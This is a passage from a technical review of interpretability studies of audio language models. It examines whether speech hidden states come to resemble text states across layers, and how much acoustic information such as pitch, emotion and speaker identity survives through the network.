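The choice of measure fully accounts for one contradiction, the one between rising cosine similarity and growing distance, because the states themselves become longer with depth. In LLaMA-Omni, Hsu and colleagues found typical lengths of about 5 at layer 8 and 40 to 45 at the last layer. For two vectors of the same length $r$,

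$$d=r\sqrt{2-2\cos}.$$

If $r$ grows from 5 to 40, the distance stays constant only if $1-\cos$ shrinks by a factor of 64, for example when the cosine rises from 0.36 to 0.99. If it shrinks by less, the vectors end up further apart. Xiang and colleagues interpret the growing distance as a difference in magnitude between speech and text that the model preserves. But the distance would grow this way even if speech and text states always had equal lengths. Each layer also normalises its input before using it, and after this step the speech and text states in the last layer of LLaMA-Omni differ in length by only about 5%.

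The rising cosine could also be an artefact if the component shared by all states grows with depth. Values for recordings paired with the wrong transcript would expose such an effect, but Xiang and colleagues do not report them. Two other results suggest that a shared component is not the whole explanation. First, the matches between words and sounds are in the right order, which a component that is the same at every position cannot produce. Second, ALAS largely removes the shared component by scoring each text token relative to the others, yet the best layer for Qwen2-Audio on tasks about meaning is still the last one.

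These results still leave the shape of the cosine curve uncertain. The rank correlation is a single average for each checkpoint, so it does not show at which depth the matches become ordered. The cosine could easily be corrected by first subtracting the mean speech state and the mean text state at each layer, but no one has published the resulting curves.

Averaging over the sentence does not seem to explain why some similarity profiles rise across layers and others peak. The Spirit LM paper and Mousavi and colleagues compared individual words instead, and also found that similarity increased well beyond the early layers.

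Differences between models are harder to dismiss, because they appear even when the procedure is the same. Hsu and colleagues applied one procedure to four models. Two had a band of high similarity in the middle layers, one had high similarity throughout, and Qwen2-Audio had almost none before the last layers. In Qwen2-Audio, CKA and the ALAS scores on tasks about meaning are highest at the final layer, and Xiang and colleagues found that similarity increases steadily across layers. All three measures therefore show the greatest similarity in the late layers. Their results differ in the middle layers, where CKA is close to zero although many speech states apparently match the right words.

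A few very large coordinates could explain why CKA is so low there. Under Murphy and colleagues' approximation, two unrelated sets of 100 states score 0.07 only if they vary along about eight directions. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so such a low score suggests that a handful of directions dominate at least one of the sets. CKA then mostly compares those directions, and word content in the other directions barely affects the score.

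The lengths of the states support this explanation. Hsu and colleagues found that speech states in Qwen2-Audio are up to 45 times as long as text states at some depth, but somewhat shorter than text states at the last layer. Since each layer adds its result to the existing state, a very long state changes direction only slightly from one layer to the next. This would also explain why 21 of the 33 speech layers in the Qwen2-Audio grid on SpeechMMLU best match the same text layer, number 19. The explanation is easy to test by computing CKA on the normalised states that each layer receives, or after removing the largest coordinates, but no one has reported either test. If the middle band appeared, the reported "Representation Failure" would be an artefact of how similarity was measured.

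For Qwen2.5-Omni and similar models, the remaining disagreement is about roughly the last quarter of the network. CKA places convergence in layers 10 to 21, while ALAS places it at layer 22 or later in a Qwen-Omni model. Lee and colleagues found a slight late decline in similarity in SALMONN and attributed it to the model's text-only output. This explanation cannot hold in general, because Qwen2-Audio also outputs only text and its similarity increases in the last layers.

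To settle the question, researchers would need to apply all the measures to the same model and recordings, with word times from a separate recogniser and wrong transcripts as a baseline at every layer. No one has done this for any audio language model, or compared speech states with transcript states in the version of Phi-4-Multimodal that produced the falling curve. Spirit LM takes discrete speech tokens, while the other models in the table take continuous vectors, and no one has tested the two kinds with the same procedure.

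### Similarity and the accuracy gap

If speech states that resemble text states are easier for the later layers to use, models with higher similarity should have a smaller accuracy gap. Xiang and colleagues tested this by averaging cosine similarity over all layers and fitting a straight line between that average and the gap, with one point per training checkpoint. Similarity accounted for 75% of the variation in the gap among LoRA models ($R^2=0.75$) and 39% among fully fine-tuned models. Their Alignment Path Score, which compares individual tokens, predicted the gap slightly better for LoRA models ($R^2=0.81$) but no better for fully fine-tuned ones. Euclidean distance predicted the gap only within a family of models. With LoRA, its $R^2$ was 0.64 for the Qwen models and 0.88 for the Llama models.

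These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the checkpoints are not independent. The published results include five checkpoints for each model, so each fit uses about 20 points from only four training runs. During a run, similarity rises and the gap shrinks, so anything else that improves steadily with training would also correlate with the gap.

The gap between speech and text scores can also shrink because the model gets worse on text. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, the gap fell from 40.9 to 19.0 points between the first and last checkpoint. The speech score rose by 16.9 points and the text score fell by 5.1, so almost a quarter of the narrowing came from worse answers to written questions.

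Xiang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation under full fine-tuning to the greater freedom of the weights, which may lead to overfitting and noise. A simpler explanation is that the gap varies less across the fully fine-tuned checkpoints (9.1 to 22.6 points) than across the LoRA checkpoints (15.6 to 53.2 points). A narrower range lowers $R^2$ even if the underlying relationship is equally strong.

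Comparisons between separately developed models offer little support for the link. Mousavi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.43 between accuracy and their score, on which lower values mean better alignment. The correlation is in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. Among the models Hsu and colleagues studied, LLaMA-Omni has high CKA at nearly every layer but the largest gap on SpeechMMLU, about 59 points. Qwen2-Audio, which has no middle band, has a gap of 43 points, while Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o have gaps of 3 and 7. The order changes on BBH, where Qwen2-Audio has the smallest gap of the four, at 2.2 points, and Qwen2.5-Omni has the largest, at 12.8.

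Some of these gaps reflect problems other than understanding speech. In a rerun on 300 BBH questions, most with two possible answers, Qwen2-Audio got only 42% right from text and 49% from speech. A model that does so badly on text has little accuracy to lose when the questions are spoken. In the same rerun, the scoring program could not read the format of 114 of LLaMA-Omni's 300 spoken answers on each benchmark and counted them as wrong.

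Training a model to make its states more similar is a more direct test. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and added a reward for similarity between the states of its answers to spoken and written questions. In Phi-4-Multimodal, this raised average accuracy on speech from 73.2% to 75.8%. Accuracy on text also rose, from 81.0% to 82.2%, so the gap between speech and text narrowed by only 1.4 points. Rewarding similarity only in layers 11 to 20 of 32 gave 75.5% accuracy on speech, while rewarding it only in the first ten or the last two layers helped less.

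In Qwen2.5-Omni, the same reward lowered accuracy on speech from 77.1% to 76.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that forcing similarity at every layer restricts a highly trained model too much for it to process speech well. However, the two benchmarks have 3,074 and 455 questions, so their average has a sampling error of about one point. The drop in Qwen2.5-Omni could be due to chance, and so could the difference in Phi-4-Multimodal between rewarding similarity in the middle layers and rewarding it in all layers.

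## Reading the spoken words out of speech states

Decoding methods directly test whether a speech state reveals which word the speaker is saying. Similarity scores can show only that speech states come to resemble text states. Two studies that used decoding found the words at different depths. Sternberg and colleagues found them mainly in the intermediate layers of SIMS models. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found almost no words in the first half of two other models and the most at or near the final layer.

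### Three decoders

Each of the three decoders that Sternberg and colleagues used takes one speech state and returns a ranked list of words. Their main model is the SIMS model built on Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion parameters and 28 layers. Its vocabulary contains 500 speech units as well as text tokens, so the logit lens can show whether a state maps to speech or text, and to which word.

The latent lens compares speech states directly with text states. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) introduced it for image tokens in *LatentLens*. They argue that the natural comparison for a state inside a network is another internal state, not a vocabulary entry. They ran almost three million image captions through each language model, stored the text states from eight layers, and described each image token by its nearest neighbours among them.

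Sternberg and colleagues use a simpler version. At each layer, they average each word's states over its occurrences in written text, then rank the words by the cosine similarity between their averages and the speech state. This applies the relative test of convergence to single words.

One set of linear probes predicts the current word and another predicts the next. The candidates for both are the 10,000 most frequent text tokens plus the words in the test.

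The main score for all three decoders is cumulative recall, the share of words $w$ that reach the top ten somewhere in their interval $S(w)$ by layer $L$:

$$R(L)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{w\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{rank}_i^{(\ell)}(w)\le 10\ \text{for some}\ \ell\le L,\ i\in S(w)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of spoken words in the test. Only a word's first token has to match, so a word that the tokenizer splits counts as recovered once its first token appears.

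### From speech tokens to text tokens and back

Sternberg and colleagues first added up the probability that the logit lens assigns to all text tokens and to all speech tokens, before looking for particular words. With spoken input to the Llama model, speech tokens dominate in layers 0 to 2, text tokens from layer 2 to layer 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28. With written input, text tokens dominate in every layer.

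Training requires the return to speech at the end, because the model has to predict the next speech unit. The other two phases are harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 text tokens, so a state that gave every token equal probability would put more than 99% of the total on text. Sternberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the top 200 tokens and found the same pattern. But if those 200 come from the combined vocabulary, the top 200 in a random ranking would also be almost all text.

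The early speech phase may be trivial too. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output. If the SIMS model keeps this arrangement, a state that has barely changed since the input will decode to the speech unit it came from. The argument that the middle layers are text-like therefore depends on whether the decoders find the right words.

### How many words the decoders recover

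The 282 fact prompts cover arithmetic, opposites, capital cities and similar topics, and each recording stops before the answer. For natural speech, Sternberg and colleagues took 300 utterances from each of seven corpora, which include audiobooks, talks, parliamentary speeches and Wikipedia articles read aloud. The table gives top-ten recall for the Llama model, with the frequency-matched baseline in brackets.

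| Decoder | Recordings | Current word | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fact prompts | 61.9% | 23.9% |
| Logit lens | Natural speech | 71.7% | 27.1% |
| Latent lens | Fact prompts | 68.1% (14.8%) | 41.2% (11.3%) |
| Latent lens | Natural speech | 40.3% (6.3%) | 20.0% (6.4%) |
| Linear probe | Fact prompts | 87.7% (9.3%) | 30.6% (6.8%) |
| Linear probe | Natural speech | 89.4% (8.2%) | 57.4% (6.7%) |

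The published baseline curve for the logit lens lies well below the recall for the spoken words. Under the strictest rule, which accepts only the top-ranked token, the logit lens still recovers 37.2% of current words and 10.3% of next words in the fact prompts.

The current word is therefore easier to find than the next one with every decoder, partly because the next word is often uncertain. After "United", both "Kingdom" and "States" are reasonable. The fact prompts avoid this problem because each has only one correct answer. At the last word of the prompt, the logit lens ranks that answer in the top ten in 41.6% of cases and first in 23.2%. In "The capital of the United Kingdom is", for example, "London" becomes readable although nobody says it.

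All the answer scores in the study are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests that this test used 125 prompts rather than all 282. If so, the 41.6% has a margin of error of about nine points. The control is also weak for answers, because a word that is merely as common as "London" may have nothing to do with capitals. Beating it shows only that the state points to the right topic. Comparing "London" with "Paris" and "Madrid" would show whether the state contains the answer itself.

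On natural speech, the latent lens recovers fewer words, but its baseline also falls by more than half. Natural speech contains a wider variety of words, so each word may have more competitors in the ranking, which could explain both drops. Results vary widely between corpora, from 24.5% for the Wikipedia recordings to 76.3% for VCTK, a set of short sentences read by many speakers.

Five of the seven corpora were also part of the training data that Maimon and colleagues describe for SIMS. However, the latent lens scores highest on the other two, VCTK and the spoken image captions of Flickr8k, so familiar recordings do not explain its success. The probes may benefit more from familiarity, since they were trained on data from People's Speech and their next-word recall is 70.9% on that corpus, compared with 39% to 58% on the others.

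Measured layer by layer, recall peaks in the later intermediate layers with all three decoders and then falls towards the output. With the latent lens, this fall means that the speech states move away from the text states of the same words near the output. Spirit LM, which also generates speech tokens, fits this pattern, since its similarity rose only until layer 20 of 32.

### How a word becomes readable

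In a recording of the word "teacher", the logit lens first gives "tea", then "teach", and finally "teacher". For "Pakistan", it gives "pack", then "istan", and finally the whole word. The early readings in the previous examples also match the sounds so far, since "king" is the start of "kingdom" and "why" is "white" without its final consonant.

Halfway through "kingdom", the model has received the units for "king" but not the rest, so "king" is a reasonable reading. This helps explain why Sternberg and colleagues recovered only 9.2% of words at their first position.

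It also helps explain why the word can be read at so few positions. Before the decisive sound, a shorter or different word fits equally well. Afterwards, the state may already be starting to represent what comes next. When a word is in the top ten at some layer, it appears there at no more than two positions in 82.2% of cases, although the median word has six positions. Looking only at the final quarter of each word recovers 38.6% of words, slightly more than the final position alone but far fewer than the 61.7% recovered when any position counts. Some words can be identified before they end, and errors in Whisper's word timings could also move the best position away from the end.

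A current word could also be readable because the model predicted it from the words before it, rather than because it recognised the sound. For example, "of" is easy to guess after "capital". But a word predicted from context should already be readable at its first position, and few words are. Recordings of single words are better evidence because they contain no context to predict from.

Readings can also settle on the wrong word. In one recording, the reading for "lime" passes through "lie" and ends at "line". Sternberg and colleagues present these cases as exploratory and do not count how often they occur. Their control words match in frequency but not in sound, so the baseline cannot show how often a state distinguishes "lime" from "line". A baseline of similar-sounding words would measure this.

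### What cumulative recall overstates

The 62% figure for the logit lens counts words that may be readable at different depths, and the cumulative curve still counts a word after it stops being readable. The figure is therefore not the share of words that are readable in the middle of the network.

Of the words that the logit lens recovers, only 37.7% stay in the top ten for at least five consecutive layers, and 17.3% for at least ten. The words that last at least five layers make up about 23% of all words. Averaging over positions instead of taking the maximum lowers recall from 61.7% to 22.9%.

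The frequency-matched baseline corrects for words having many chances to appear, but it does not show that the rest of the network can rely on the readings. A word that appears at one position in two layers counts as much as one that stays for fifteen layers, even though later layers have much less opportunity to use the briefer one.

### Readable words and factual accuracy

If the text-like states help a model retrieve facts, models whose speech states allow more of the spoken words to be read out should score higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge. Sternberg and colleagues tested this by pairing each true statement with a false one from the same category, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and "The color of a banana is red". A model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the recording of the true statement.

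Across models, accuracy on this test has a rank correlation of 0.70 with recall of the current word and 0.65 with recall of the next word. The reported p-values, 0.0053 and 0.0119, match a sample of 14 models. These models differ in size, starting weights and training data, and several barely transcribe speech.

That mixture limits what the correlation can show. Suppose seven models scored low on both measures and seven scored high on both, with no relationship within either group. The expected rank correlation would still be about 0.75. The reported correlation could therefore come from the difference between models with and without useful text training, rather than from a benefit of each additional readable word. Sternberg and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

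Comparing questions within one model avoids this problem. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* with Qwen3-Omni, a later model in the Qwen-Omni series. They took 87 trivia questions that the model answered correctly from text but not from speech, and used the logit lens to look for the answer in the middle layers. The answer was readable for 83% of the questions when they were written and 62% when they were spoken. The lower figure for speech fits the idea that readable answers help. But the model got all of the spoken questions wrong, including the 62% with readable answers, so readability is not enough. We cannot tell how much it improves the model's chances of answering correctly without the same figures for questions that the model answered correctly from speech.

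### Later readings in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio

Billa applied the logit lens to Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, an audio language model from Fixie AI built on Llama 3.1 8B. Both models output only text. Billa measured precision, the fraction of top-ranked tokens that appear anywhere in the transcript, averaged over 1,000 utterances.

A separate probe predicts the transcript as a sequence of characters. At each position it predicts a character or a blank, and it merges repeated characters that have no blank between them. Its score is one minus the character error rate, so a perfect transcript scores 1.

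| Layer | Ultravox, word precision | Qwen2-Audio, word precision | Ultravox, character score | Qwen2-Audio, character score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.135 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 28 | 0.174 | 0.226 | not given | not given |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.218 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

In Ultravox, precision is near zero until about layer 16, reaches 0.08 at layer 20, and doubles between layer 28 and the last layer, 31. In Qwen2-Audio, it peaks at 0.23 at layer 28. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Billa decoded only the speech positions in Ultravox but every position in Qwen2-Audio.

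In Qwen2-Audio, the character probe's score stays at about 0.50 through layer 20 and then falls to 0.29, while word precision rises. So the information about the spoken words is already present in the earlier layers, but only later takes a form that the output matrix can turn into words.

Billa attributes the high score at layer 0 to a "cross-attention encoder", but Chu and colleagues, who built the model, describe a Whisper encoder with a pooling layer. Either way, much of the work of identifying the words happens in the encoder and adapter, before the language model's first layer. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the output of Qwen2-Audio's adapter, averaged over each word, and it identified 69.7% of the words. The same kind of probe identified 38.8% for SALMONN and 32.3% for Phi-4-Multimodal.

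Ògúnrèmí and colleagues also looked up the nearest input embedding for each vector from the adapter. Many of the nearest tokens were meaningful. In one French sentence, the vectors for "mort" (dead) were close to "died", and those for "mardi" (Tuesday) were close to "Sunday". They could explain up to half of the words this way, depending on the model and language. Some words can therefore be read at the input by comparing vectors with the input embeddings, even though the logit lens finds almost nothing there.

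In Ultravox, the character score rises from 0.03 to 0.20, so text seems to become clearer inside the language model. The real difference from Qwen2-Audio may be smaller than the difference in scores, because the scores do not correct for frame rate. The probe can output at most one character per position, and English spoken at 2.5 words per second has about 14 characters per second, counting spaces. Qwen2-Audio has 25 positions per second, which is enough. With ten positions per second, the probe could output at most about 70% of the characters, however clearly the model's states encoded them.

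Billa also tested how useful the words decoded from layer 31 of Ultravox are by giving them to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy classified news topics with 88.1% accuracy, slightly better than Ultravox at 86.7%. On sentiment, it reached only 51.3%, close to chance, while Ultravox reached 84.2%. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but a missing "not" can reverse a sentiment. Since Ultravox usually gets the sentiment right, it must have information that the logit lens misses at that layer.

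### Why the two studies find words at different depths

In SIMS, the last layers have to produce speech units, which explains why the user's words are harder to read there. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in PersonaPlex, which processes the user's speech while generating its own. As a user said "explain their pros and cons", likely next words could be read from the intermediate layers, such as "pro" after "their" and "cons" after "and". The final layers instead represented the model's own output, which is mostly silence while the user speaks. This is only one example, but it comes from a model with a different design from SIMS.

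This reason to move away from text doesn't apply to Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Almost nothing uses their last layer's output at speech positions, because no layer follows and the written answer starts only after the speech. But the text models they are built on were trained to predict the next token at every position, and the last layers probably still do this when the input is speech.

If so, some of the words decoded from the late layers in Billa's results are predictions rather than transcriptions. The score doesn't separate the two, because a token from anywhere in the transcript counts as a match. For a recording that contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", Ultravox's decoded text read "the House of Commons in July". The speaker never said "in July", though it is a plausible continuation. Scoring the current word and the next word separately, as Sternberg and colleagues do, would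 show how much of the increase at layer 31 comes from prediction.

Text output explains the high scores in the final layers, but not the low scores in the middle layers. Qwen3-Omni's 48-layer language model also outputs text, yet Fan and colleagues found readable words in its middle layers. In one clip, the speaker names an organ that the written question does not mention, and "kidney" ranks first at layer 17. The signal is sparse, as in SIMS, with only 4% to 30% of audio positions carrying the relevant concept in the middle layers.

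The clip is one of seven that Fan and colleagues selected as illustrations. Their broader test used 140 clips of speech and other sounds, each with a multiple-choice question. They took the correct answer's best rank across all audio positions and layers 17 to 38, and the median over clips was 2,297 out of 152,064 tokens. That is far from readable, although the answer is often not a word in the recording. When they used the ranks to choose among the four options, swapping in the wrong recording lowered accuracy by 7.8 points in the middle layers and by 22.6 points in the last layers. So in this text-output model, some words are readable in the middle layers, but the evidence from the audio is strongest near the end, as in Ultravox.

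Scoring also explains part of the disagreement. If a word has six speech positions and ranks first at two of them, Sternberg and colleagues would count it as fully recovered, but precision over positions would be only 0.33. In their Llama model, 37.2% of words rank first somewhere. If each did so at two of six positions, all in the same layer, that layer's precision would be about 0.12. The real figure is probably lower because the readings are spread over many layers, though matches with other words in the transcript would raise it. Under Billa's score, the middle layers of SIMS might therefore look almost as empty of spoken words as those of Ultravox.

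Matching only English words may also miss correct readings in the Qwen models, because a correct Chinese word would count as an error. Fan and colleagues found that 38.5% of the top-ranked words in the middle layers of Qwen3-Omni were Chinese, although the clips and questions were in English. Billa describes Qwen2-Audio's decoded text as fragmented and multilingual. Missed Chinese words might also explain why the logit lens recovers only 32.9% of the words from the SIMS model built on Qwen2.5, about half as many as from the Llama model, although linear probes do about equally well on both (87.1% and 87.7%).

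The logit lens is unreliable in early layers because training fits the output matrix to the last layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the method favours some tokens until the very end of the network and works poorly on several text models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top predictions in early layers are mostly rare tokens and are hard to trust. For image tokens, Krojer and colleagues judged 24% of states interpretable with the logit lens and 68% with the latent lens, averaged over models and layers.

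Qwen2-Audio also shows this delay at text positions. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens at the positions where the model writes a transcript, using 100 recordings in each of six languages. The probability of the token that the model goes on to write stays low until about layer 20, then rises sharply. Even though the model is about to output the word, the word becomes readable with the logit lens no earlier than words do at speech positions. The delay at speech positions is therefore weak evidence that speech becomes text-like later than text does.

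This explanation is less convincing for Ultravox, because the character probe also rises late there and does not depend on the output matrix. Another of Billa's probes, which predicts how often each letter occurs in an utterance, peaks at layer 16 but explains only 16% of the variation there. A better test would be to apply the latent lens to layers 8 to 16 of Ultravox. If it found the spoken words there, the logit lens would be missing them; otherwise, the language model in Ultravox would take longer than SIMS to bring speech into a text-like form.

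## What speech states carry beyond the transcript

Researchers can use the logit lens and linear probes to find spoken words in speech states, but a recording also carries pitch, loudness, mood and the speaker's voice, none of which appear in a transcript. Speech states could converge on the written words and lose everything else. They could converge on a more general meaning that a sentence in another language or a nonverbal sound might share. Or they could come to resemble text states while keeping some acoustic information.

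A remainder would limit how similar speech and text states can look. Suppose a speech state is the text state $t$ of the same word plus a remainder $r$ at a right angle to it. Then

$$\cos(t+r,\,t)=\frac{\|t\|}{\sqrt{\|t\|^2+\|r\|^2}}.$$

The cosine is 0.89 if the remainder is half as long as the text state and 0.71 if the two are equally long, even though the word is fully present either way. CKA is less sensitive to some remainders because, within a single recording, it subtracts the average state, which removes anything constant, such as the speaker's gender. The band of high CKA in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni is therefore compatible with a large remainder.

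### Pitch, loudness and voice across layers

Billa trained linear probes to predict pitch and energy (a measure of loudness) at nine layers of Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, using 1,000 utterances. Billa scored the probes by $R^2$ and used Whisper's encoder as a comparison.

| Model | Energy, layer 0 | Energy, layer 31 | Pitch, layer 0 | Pitch, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
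| Ultravox | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Whisper encoder | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Energy stays almost as decodable at the last layer as at the first. Pitch decodability declines more, and in Qwen2-Audio over half of that decline comes between layers 16 and 24. In Ultravox, most of the pitch information is already missing, or at least not linearly readable, when speech enters the language model.

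A property present at the input stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel or outweigh it, so energy can survive even if the model does not use it.

The decline is much steeper in Gemma-4-12B, a Google model with no speech encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and maps each piece to the language model's input with a single linear projection. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed all 48 layers with TIMIT, a set of read sentences with a label for every speech sound. The probes can't read pitch at the input, but their $R^2$ for pitch reaches 0.93 at layer 4, then falls to 0.46 at layer 24 and 0.24 at layer 48. For energy, $R^2$ falls from 0.94 at layer 5 to 0.03 at the last layer.

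Gemma's later layers keep coarse information about the speaker but lose finer detail. A probe can identify the individual speaker with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6 but only 1.6% at layer 24. The speaker's gender can still be identified almost perfectly through the last layer. Individual speech sounds are easiest to identify at layer 11 and mostly unreadable by layer 24. Rahul and colleagues did not probe for whole words, so their results don't show whether words replace the sounds at that depth.

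Two studies disagree about how much information beyond the transcript survives in Qwen2.5-Omni. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings from Expresso, in which four speakers read the same sentences in different styles, such as whispered, laughing or sad. They trained probes on three speakers to recognise seven styles and tested them on the fourth. Guessing would give 14% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy fell only from 81% at the adapter to 74% at the last layer. In Qwen2-Audio, it stayed between 78% and 80% throughout the language model.

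In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead found that information about the speaker's voice was hard to recover from later layers. Using synthetic voices, they probed Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for the speaker's age group, gender and emotion. Accuracy was high in layers 0 to 6, dropped at layer 7 and ended near chance. A probe for the intent of a spoken command improved sharply at layer 7. They conclude that the models suppress information about the voice as they extract the content.

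Their own training results suggest that the probes missed something in Qwen2.5-Omni. They trained the models to adapt answers to the speaker, so that if a child asks how to fix a lamp, for example, the model tells the child to find an adult. An answer scores 1 if it suits the speaker, 0 if it is general and −1 if it suits the wrong kind of speaker, so a model that ignored the voice would average about zero.

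Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.01 on age. Training only layers 15 to 27 raised this to 0.75, and training only layers 20 to 27 raised it to 0.58. These layers can use only information that reaches them, so the states after layer 19 must still contain information about the speaker's age. In Kimi-Audio, the same training left the scores near zero, so that model may lose the information. The probes used only 100 recordings per class, which may have been too few to find a weaker signal in states with thousands of dimensions.

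### Concepts that depend on the sound in Qwen3-Omni

The middle-layer speech states of Qwen3-Omni contain readable words, but these need not be a transcript. Fan and colleagues argue that the words are concepts the model infers from the sound. Their main evidence comes from the 140 multiple-choice clips (57 of speech and 83 of other sounds). For each clip, they choose the answer that ranks highest in the logit lens at the audio positions.

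The recording comes before the question, so these states cannot contain anything from the written answers. The logit lens may still score some words highly whatever the input, and the correct answer may happen to be one of them. To control for this, Fan and colleagues keep the question and answers the same and replace only the waveform, with either silence or another clip from the same category. Any change in the result must then come from the sound. The table gives accuracy balanced across the four answer positions, so chance is 25%.

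| Layers of Qwen3-Omni | Correct recording | Silence | Wrong recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (up to 16) | 41.0% | 38.0% | 31.8% |
| Middle (17 to 38) | 40.0% | 21.8% | 32.2% |
| Late (39 onwards) | 48.9% | 34.7% | 26.3% |

The recording makes no measurable difference at the input compared with silence. The difference becomes significant at about 12% of the network's depth (roughly layer 6) and is largest in the middle layers, from 35% to 80% of depth. Fan and colleagues found the same contrast between early and middle layers in Qwen2.5-Omni.

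The advantage of correct recordings over silence grows from the early layers to the middle ones because accuracy with silence falls, not because the correct answer becomes easier to read. Silence is also an imperfect control, since it takes up fewer audio positions and so gives each word fewer chances to rank highly. Wrong recordings have nearly as many positions as correct ones, and the advantage over them is smallest in the middle layers and largest in the late ones. The signal from the sound is therefore clearest in the middle layers only when the comparison is with silence.

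A large share of the readings are Chinese words, although the inputs are English, and this is the strongest sign that the readings are more than a transcript. A general preference for common Chinese tokens cannot explain this, because the Chinese word for "music" ranks first somewhere in 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips. The same idea can also appear in several languages at once, including English, Spanish, German and Italian, and words for related ideas appear too. In a clip of a rolling skateboard, the Chinese word for "rolling" becomes readable first, then "skateboard", then the Chinese word for "skiing".

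These readings fit a general meaning better than an English transcript, but they don't show that the model represents speech differently from text. The semantic hub hypothesis predicts that written English also passes through a space shared across languages. If written English produces as many Chinese readings in Qwen3-Omni as speech does, speech states are no different from text states in this respect. Fan and colleagues do not report how many it produces. Many of their clips are also music or other sounds, which have no transcript.

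Fan and colleagues' main example of inference from speech is a clip in which a speaker asks which president was forced to resign. The model's attempt to transcribe the clip is garbled, yet "water" and "gate" rank first at neighbouring positions, and "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" also become readable. They interpret this as a chain of inference. A simpler explanation is that the speaker says "Watergate", since long words also become readable in pieces in SIMS models. Fan and colleagues accept that a failed transcription does not prove that nobody spoke the words. Listening to the clip could settle whether the speaker says "Watergate".

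They also gave the model each clip twice, once as audio and once as a caption that the model had written under instructions not to mention emotion. On 27 clips where the two runs disagreed, the speaker's role was readable in 88.9% of the audio runs and 70.4% of the caption runs. Of 39 emotional states readable from the audio, 33 were missing from the caption runs, which is partly to be expected because the captions were meant to leave out emotion. On a separate benchmark of 1,000 clips, answers from audio were 7.6 points more accurate than answers from captions. For the speech clips, a full transcript would be a fairer comparison, because a caption can also leave out spoken words.

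### Where Qwen3-Omni uses the sound

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see what they change. Fan and colleagues chose ten clips for which Qwen3-Omni answered correctly with the audio but wrongly with the spectrogram set to zero. They then copied the states at the audio positions from the normal run into the run without sound, one band of layers at a time.

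Copying the early layers restored all ten correct answers, copying the middle layers restored nine, and copying the late layers restored none. By about layer 39, the model has therefore moved the information needed to answer from the audio positions to the later text positions. Copying the middle-layer states at the text positions alone also restored nine of the ten answers.

Logit lens readings at audio positions match the recording best in the late layers, where those positions no longer affect the answer. A word's readability is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. Patching does not show that the readable words are what affects the answer either, because it copies whole states, including pitch, loudness and anything else they hold.

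Fan and colleagues also deleted one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged, and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Removing the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 points, while removing any single interior layer never lowered it by more than 10 points, or four clips. Either the conversion from sound to meaning is spread over many layers, or neighbouring layers can make up for a missing one. The study covers one family of models and uses a small set of clips, with several examples picked by hand. Most of the clips are not speech, so results for speech alone could differ.

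### Tone of voice at the point of answering

Tone or gender can affect an answer only if the information reaches the position where the model produces that answer. *AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens at the end of prompts such as "The speaker's gender is". The researchers tested Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and DeSTA2, with 500 recordings for each of four attributes: gender, language, emotion and the animal making a sound. At each layer, they counted how often the correct label scored higher than the other labels. They averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers that did better.

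In Qwen2-Audio, which has 32 layers, this average is layer 24.4 for gender, 28.2 for animals, 28.6 for language and 29.9 for emotion. Emotion also comes last in the other two models. The labels therefore become readable at the answer position mostly in the last quarter of the network, well after the middle layers.

Blocking the final token from attending to the audio positions lowered accuracy in most cases. The model therefore retrieves much of this information directly from the speech states just before it answers, so those states must still hold it.

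*AudioLens* also reports that information about the attribute rises with depth when the model answers correctly, but peaks and then declines when it answers wrongly. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers sorted the recordings. A recording counts as wrong if another label wins at the last layer, so the score for the wrong group must end at zero, whatever it was at earlier layers.

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) compared what audio language models' states contain with what the models answer. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on recordings whose wording gives little or no clue to the answer. In IViE, speakers read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" as either statements or questions. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors read the same lines with different emotions.

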